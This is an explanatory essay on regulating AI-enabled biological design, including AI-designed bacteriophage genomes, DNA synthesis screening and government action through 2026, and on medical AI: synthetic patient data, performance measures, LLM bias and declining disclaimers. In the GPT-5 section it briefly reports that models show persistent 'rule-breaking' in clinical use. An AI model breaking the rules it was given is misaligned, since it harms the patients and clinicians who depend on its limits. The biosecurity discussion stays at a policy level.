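The higher threshold now looks too high even for general-purpose models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. If that continues, the models that fall below a fixed computing threshold will be more capable every year.

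General-purpose models have also begun to do work that used to need specialized ones. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 models could design new proteins, and laboratory tests showed signs that some of the proteins bound to their intended targets. Specialized models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, and designing a protein that binds to a target falls far short of designing a pathogen. Still, a rule that covers only models trained on very large biological datasets could miss such systems. Bloomfield and colleagues wrote that general-purpose tools and combinations of models would increasingly count as biological models, but their two initial classes do not clearly cover them.

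### Learning first, or controlling synthesis

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, deputy director of the biodefense graduate program at George Mason University, thought the proposal was premature. According to Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules*, she said that people wrongly imagine AI has made biological weapons easy to produce, and that regulators need to understand what biological models can do before regulating them. Cicero replied at the same event that policymakers should listen to what developers expect of the next generation of models, and that automated laboratories might reduce the expertise an attacker needs. She told Time that the risk could become real within 20 years, "and maybe even much less".

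Ouagrham-Gormley's objection is stronger against restrictions than against evaluations, because a required evaluation is one way to get the knowledge she asks for. Her objection also applies to the design of the tests, since a threshold set in advance could be based on the wrong thing if nobody knows which parts of the work a model makes easier.

Waiting also works only if there is time to act once the evidence is in. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues for building several layers of defense before the capability is undeniable. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) prompted the essay. The team used the Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Hernandez-Boussard was not an author. Of the 285 designs the team tested, 16 worked, according to Arc Institute, and some combinations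 killed *E. coli* that had become resistant to natural viruses of the same kind. Such viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics cannot.

The forum was right to expect rapid progress, since Evo's genomes had still been rough two years earlier. It is much less clear whether the forum was right about the danger. The genome has just 11 genes. Tom Ellis, a genome engineer at Imperial College London quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, called it "literally the smallest" and easiest genome to design and make, and noted that the Covid virus's genome is six times as long. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* also cautions that the study does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus.

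David Baker, a protein designer, and George Church, a geneticist, accepted in a 2024 article in *Science* that bad actors could misuse protein design, but they would put the controls on DNA synthesis. As Bloomfield and colleagues summarize the argument, a design on a computer harms no one by itself, so it is enough to oversee the point at which someone turns it into physical DNA. Screening DNA orders is attractive because it applies to every order, whichever model produced the design and whether or not the model's developer cooperated with regulators.

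Bloomfield and colleagues agreed that the law should require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. But no country had such a law in 2024, and a new White House directive covered only buyers with federal funding. Even a universal requirement would leave some risk that a malicious person could make something dangerous undetected. They therefore wanted controls on models as well as screening. That seems right as long as each has gaps, although screening is arguably more urgent because only it still works after someone has published a model's weights. Church has since co-signed *A call for built-in biosecurity safeguards for generative AI tools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which suggests that he no longer thinks controls on synthesis are enough.

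Openness itself is also in dispute. BMJ Group's *Developments in AI designed viruses* argues that such research must be done in the open. Gavi's article grants that openness speeds up discovery, but points out that a tool is harder to control once many people have it. The forum leans toward the first view, presuming openness and reserving restrictions for models that fail a test.

### Government action by December 2026

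No government appears to have adopted the forum's central proposal, a mandatory evaluation of advanced biological models before release. In a commentary that *Science* published with the bacteriophage study, Inglesby and his Johns Hopkins colleague Moritz Hanke wrote that the ability to compose viral genomes with AI now exists, but "the governance to safely steer it does not" (quoted in CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*). They recommended leaving sensitive viral sequences out of training data and adapting existing safety frameworks to genome design. They also went further than the forum by saying that nobody should use such sequences to generate genomes of pathogens that infect eukaryotes.

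Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature* reports that the two called the exclusion of human viruses from Evo's training "commendable" and suggested that oversight might come from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the World Health Organization. Hanke told The New York Times (2026) that developers "don't get any guidance from anywhere" on such precautions. About a week earlier, the NIH had introduced a policy against high-risk research, but the policy concerns experiments, which the government already oversaw before the forum appeared.

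Other parts of the proposal had not got much further. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the federal policy on screening DNA orders. In August 2026 *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, still made recommendations on screening, biological data and biological AI tools, and included an appendix of legislative proposals. In Britain, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments for using AI to strengthen the country's resilience to biological threats.

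Governments have done more about general-purpose models. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers must assess and reduce biological risks from such models if they pose "systemic risk." GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers have so much discretion over their methods that regulators struggle to compare the results. The law presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations, more than four times what Evo 2 used. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security titled a November 2025 article *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law — For Now*.

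The US arrangement for general-purpose models is formally voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework giving the government access to the top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the arrangement amounts to licensing in practice. That same month, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

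This gives officials some of the power the forum wanted them to have, but over a different set of models and without a law defining it. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration would not disclose how the framework works. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether officials had set thresholds in advance or tested for biological risks at all.

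## Generative AI, synthetic data and medical regulation, 2025 to 2026

Hospitals hold few records of some groups of patients, and prediction models often serve those groups badly. Developers can now try to make up for the shortage by using generative AI to create as many artificial patients as they need. Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025) argue in *Synthetic data, synthetic trust* that this can hide the problem without reducing it.

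They write about synthetic data in table form, meaning artificial patient records that imitate the statistical properties of real ones. Developers often make these records with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One network generates records and the other classifies records as real or generated, until it can no longer distinguish them. A hospital can then share the generated records where privacy rules would keep it from sharing the originals.

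### A thousand records from ten people

Koul and colleagues accept that synthetic data have clear advantages for research across hospitals that cannot pool their records. Their main worry is the use of synthetic records to bulk out a small sample, and their example is a set of 1,000 records generated from ten Native American patients. They don't work through the statistics, but the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose three of the ten have a disease. The standard error of a proportion p in a sample of n people is:

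standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the standard error is about 14.5 percentage points. An analyst who mistakes the 1,000 synthetic records for 1,000 people will get 1.4 points and conclude that the true rate is probably between 27 and 33 percent. But the data come from only ten people, which supports a range of roughly 7 to 65 percent. The generator also cannot be relied on to fill in what the ten lack. If one in 20 people in the community has some other condition, there is a 60 percent chance that none of the ten has it.

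The paper's name for the resulting mistake is synthetic trust, an "unwarranted confidence in AI models trained on synthetic data". It arises when people assume that the artificial records preserve the medical validity and the demographic diversity of real populations. Koul and colleagues propose three criteria, each with an example limit:

- The synthetic data's distribution diverges from that of the real data by no more than 10 percent.
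- The model's sensitivity, the share of ill patients it catches, drops by no more than 5 percent in underrepresented subgroups.
- The risk that someone could reidentify a real patient is no more than 1 percent.

They do not say how they chose these numbers. The first means little until someone picks a measure, and Kullback-Leibler divergence, which they recommend for comparing real and synthetic data, has no upper bound and is not a percentage. The second limit is the most relevant to bias and the hardest to check. If a developer has only three real patients with the disease to test on, a single missed case lowers sensitivity by 33 percentage points, so the developer could not detect a drop of 5.

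The criteria also conflict, since synthetic records that more closely resemble real ones reveal more about real patients. The risk is greatest in small datasets, where a rare combination of traits may identify one person. *Translation readiness of model-based synthetic tabular data in healthcare*, a later review, likewise warns that rare combinations and unusual records can leave some risk of disclosure.

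Other errors are harder to spot. For instance, obesity and poverty together make diabetes worse. A generator might reproduce the rate of each correctly but lose the link between them, and a model trained on its output could then underestimate the risk for patients who are both poor and obese. If developers keep training generators on the output of earlier ones, rare diseases and small subgroups tend to disappear from the data, a process known as model collapse.

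Koul and colleagues recommend different safeguards for each phase of development.

| Phase | Main safeguards |
|---|---|
| Generating the data | Document the method, the gaps in coverage and the ratio of synthetic to real records; compare the two distributions; have clinicians look for implausible records; check that events occur in a realistic order |
| Developing the model | Measure how far performance falls on real data; estimate how much each prediction owes to synthetic records; check that the synthetic data keep at least 80 percent of the real data's diversity |
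| Using the model | Test whether anyone could reidentify patients; watch for falling accuracy on real patients; flag predictions that rely mostly on synthetic features or concern poorly represented groups; reject those that rely on features with a high risk of being false |

These rules would be strict in the case of the ten patients. About 99 percent of the combined records would be synthetic, so a hospital would probably have to flag nearly every prediction about that group. Enforcing the rules also requires reliably tracing a prediction back to its training records, which researchers can only approximate for large neural networks.

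*Rethinking Trust in Synthetic Health Data*, which draws on seven European research projects, gives a more hopeful account. It describes synthetic records as a way for institutions to collaborate without exposing patients' identities, and as useful for testing models and studying rare diseases. The papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because imitating a large hospital database is much safer than generating a thousand synthetic patients from ten real ones. For small groups, Koul and colleagues would rather earn a community's trust and collect more real data, as Hernandez-Boussard has long recommended.

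### Whether a model is worth using

A model trained on good data may still not improve care. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to judge whether a model does. Hernandez-Boussard is one of the paper's 14 authors, and *The Lancet Digital Health* published the guidance in 2025.

The guidance covers 32 performance measures in five domains. Three assess discrimination, six assess calibration, and nine "overall" measures combine the two. Eleven classification measures count right and wrong answers at a chosen cutoff. The last three measure clinical utility, or whether using the model leads to better decisions.

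Van Calster and colleagues judge measures by two criteria. A measure should be "proper", meaning that a model with the wrong probabilities cannot be expected to beat one with the right probabilities. It should also either be purely statistical or correctly account for the harm that different errors do. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, and only the F1 score, which is popular in machine learning, meets neither.

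Their preferred measure of clinical utility is net benefit:

net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the risk at which a doctor would act. The last term follows from the definition of t. A doctor is undecided about treating a patient whose risk is t, so the chance of helping (t) times the benefit must equal the chance of treating needlessly (1 − t) times the harm. The harm is therefore t/(1 − t) times the benefit. At t = 10 percent that is one ninth, so the harm of nine needless treatments equals the benefit of one needed treatment.

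In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 patients are ill and t is 10 percent. A model flags 190 of the ill patients and 240 of the healthy ones, so its net benefit is 0.190 − 0.240/9, or 0.163. Treating everyone would score 0.200 − 0.800/9, or 0.111, and treating nobody would score zero, so the model is worth using. However, the model is only 75 percent accurate, while a program that declared everyone healthy would be 80 percent accurate.

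The guidance applies all 32 measures to ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. The test data covered 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumor. At a 10 percent cutoff, ADNEX flagged 414 of the women with malignant tumors and missed 20. It also flagged 164 women with benign tumors.

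That gives a net benefit of 0.44, and the same formula gives 0.43 for advanced surgery on everyone. The gap is small because nearly half of the women had cancer. ADNEX would have spared 296 women surgery they did not need. Each counts as one ninth of a cancer found, so together they equal about 33 cancers found. Subtracting the 20 missed cancers leaves a gain of about 13 among 894 women. The model's AUC of 0.91 does not show how modest this gain is.

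The result also depends on a judgment about how harmful a needless operation is. Clinicians from several countries put the reasonable cutoff between 5 and 40 percent. At 40 percent, a needless operation counts two thirds as much as a needed one, instead of one ninth as much at 10 percent.

ADNEX's probabilities were too low, since 23 percent more women had cancer than it predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected this, accuracy and most of the other summary measures of classification got worse, even though the probabilities were closer to the truth. This is a good practical reason to distrust improper measures. The researchers want every study to report the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks of patients with and without the outcome.

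The new guidance advises against a measure used in Hernandez-Boussard's own 2022 study of an intensive-care model, the area under the precision-recall curve, because it ignores patients whom a model correctly does not flag and varies with how common the outcome is. Deaths were rarer at Stanford than in Boston, so part of the drop that the study found at Stanford may reflect the lower death rate rather than a failing of the model.

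### GPT-5 and the models after it

Net benefit suits models that give a probability for a yes-or-no outcome. Chatbots that answer in prose are harder to score, and people have mostly judged them by exams and other benchmarks.

Hernandez-Boussard thinks the models are worse than those results suggest. In 2025 she and two co-authors published a commentary in *Nature Medicine*, "The fragile intelligence of GPT-5 in medicine". In her slides *Responsible AI in Genomics & Precision Health*, which cite the commentary, she credits OpenAI's GPT-5 with a leap in fluency and benchmark scores but calls its clinical reliability "fragile". She lists hallucinations (confident false statements), rule-breaking and latent biosecurity risks as persistent problems.

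OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 with models that have done even better on benchmarks. A 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* compared three general-purpose models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products made for clinicians. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* identifies the general-purpose models as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini scored 97.4 percent on questions from the US medical licensing exam, compared with 89.6 for OpenEvidence and 88.4 for UpToDate. On realistic health conversations, GPT scored 88.0 percent and the two clinical tools just over 60. The general-purpose models also did better on real questions from physicians.

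Hernandez-Boussard's slides recommend "clinically bounded" tools that developers build, test and interpret with medical experts, but the two products closest to that description did worse than the general models. The comparison included only two such products, and a general model may have seen published exam questions during training, though that is a weaker explanation for the results on the physicians' own questions. Experts can also test general models, so the result weakens the case for specialized products more than the case for expert testing.

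The word "fragile" has better support. Patient Safety Learning's *The illusion of readiness* (2025) describes stress tests of six leading models on six medical benchmarks. The models often answered correctly even after testers removed the image a question was about, and small changes to a question caused large swings in the results. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that 21 models did well at diagnosis when they had full information, but did worse when they had to list possible diagnoses from little information, which is how a medical visit usually begins.

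The newest evidence on bias is more reassuring than Hernandez-Boussard's earlier findings would suggest. American clinicians undertreat pain in patients from racial minorities, and an LLM might learn to do the same from their writing. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models in a total of 24 configurations. They gave each the same pain cases and changed only the patient's race and sex, which they sometimes stated outright and sometimes implied with a name.

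None of the 1,386 comparisons in this larger test showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. Every difference in pain ratings was well under one point on a ten-point scale, too small to matter. When Young and Matthews analyzed each configuration separately, six differences remained significant after correction, all favoring Black patients.

The results for opioids are less certain. In a smaller first test of four models on six cases, the authors could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a model recommended a strong opioid. They also tested mostly small or cheap models, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and asked for a short structured answer instead of a conversation. Bias may also depend on the task. In the authors' earlier audit of emergency triage, changing a patient's gender changed between 9.9 and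 43.8 percent of the answers from five commercial models, though some of them might have changed anyway.

Young and Matthews asked the models identical questions more than once, and one small model changed its pain rating in 35 percent of paired answers. The choice of model mattered even more. For white male patients, the comparison group, one model recommended the higher opioid dose in 6 percent of its answers and another in 93 percent. A hospital could therefore change its patients' treatment drastically by switching models, even if it had passed a check for racial bias.

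### The missing disclaimers

Hernandez-Boussard also warns in her slides that fewer than 1 percent of medical responses now carry a "not a medical device" disclaimer. The figure matches one in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025). *npj Digital Medicine* published the study that October, according to Morton's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*. Sharma and colleagues asked each model 500 common patient questions three times and found disclaimers in 26.3 percent of answers from 2022 models and 0.97 percent of answers from 2025 models.

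They counted answers that said the model was not a medical professional and could not replace one, which is slightly different from what the slides describe. Advice to see a doctor did not count on its own. Reis, who has also studied chatbots' answers to medical questions, considers precise referrals crucial alongside disclaimers, so the figure probably understates how cautious the answers were.

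The 2022 baseline is also weak because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 2025 figure averages four models: GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 (both zero), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (1.8 percent) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (2.1 percent). The tests ended in April 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5, so they did not cover that model.

Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall in disclaimers for medical images, from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure does not match the model-by-model results in their preprint. Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave a disclaimer for 68.8 percent of chest X-rays and about a quarter of mammograms and skin images, and the simple average across the four models is about 10 percent. The decline in disclaimers in answers to written questions is much better supported.

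The study did not test whether the decline does any harm. More accurate models gave fewer disclaimers with images, so one could argue that they needed fewer, but Sharma and colleagues respond that even a very accurate model is no substitute for professional advice. They want developers to make disclaimers a "non-optional safety feature" and adapt them to the seriousness of the question, though they do not say that a law should require this.

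### Law or professional standards

Most of Hernandez-Boussard's recent proposals for medical AI also rely on professional standards, whereas the policy forum on biological models asked for legislation. The performance guidance is advice to researchers. Koul and colleagues want "mandatory disclosure" of how developers made synthetic data but do not say who should mandate it, and they call on the scientific community to provide oversight.

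In her work on transparency, Hernandez-Boussard comes closer to calling for binding rules. She published a paper on the subject in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 with Aaron Lee, Julia Stoyanovich and Laura Biven. *Toward an Ethical Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical and Behavioral Research* (Hernandez-Boussard, Lee and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a 2024 NIH workshop in which the same four played leading parts. It records what more than 150 participants discussed, so it isn't a statement of her own views.

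Participants defined transparency as giving people the information they need to decide responsibly whether to reuse a dataset or model. They found that researchers documented their data and models only sporadically because they lacked standards, tools and incentives. MINIMAR had offered a checklist four years earlier, but participants wanted a permanent public registry of datasets and models, similar to ClinicalTrials.gov. They also proposed a database of incidents in which medical AI had caused harm. Journals and data repositories could refuse work that lacked proper documentation, which would help enforce documentation standards without a new law. The report mentions legal requirements as another possible incentive but does not draft any.

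Participants concluded that nobody can judge from synthetic records alone whether they are fit for a purpose. The developer has to document where the data came from and how they were made, and someone has to judge them against a particular task.

Hernandez-Boussard is more critical of the law's limits when she discusses chatbots for mental health. In her slides, she acknowledges that these chatbots offer support around the clock, carry less stigma and can reach many people. But she objects to a "fundamental lack of oversight", because companies can offer them as wellness tools, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate the way it regulates medical devices. She doesn't propose a rule in the slides to close this gap.

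*AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest call for government action. It is the report of a summit convened by the medical journal *JAMA*, and Hernandez-Boussard was one of its many authors. According to Handler (2025), the summit involved more than 60 experts, and the report calls for stronger oversight to ensure that tools are tested, transparent and equitable. According to Medical Dialogues' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health and Healthcare Explained*, it also calls for clear regulatory frameworks. The report suggests that the federal government may need to pay for some of this, as it did under the HITECH Act of 2009, which gave hospitals and doctors money to adopt EHRs. Health systems would get incentives to build digital infrastructure and to join efforts to learn how well AI tools work. This would most help hospitals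 that cannot afford to test a model on their own patients.

Some of the same sources contain arguments against heavier regulation. Participants in the NIH workshop wanted governance to be "flexible and lightweight" so that it would not slow research. They also saw that openness could expose patients' data or help someone hack a medical system. Their own registry might be hard to keep lightweight, since it would track consent, the origin of data, known biases and the energy used in training, and researchers would have to enter much of that by hand until better tools exist.

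*Rethinking Trust in Synthetic Health Data* lists privacy regulation among the barriers that slow innovation and risk leaving rare conditions and some populations out of research. Rules meant to protect patients can therefore contribute to the gaps in data that Hernandez-Boussard has spent years trying to close. But this argument concerns access to data, and it is a weak objection to requiring a hospital or developer to test a model before using it on patients.
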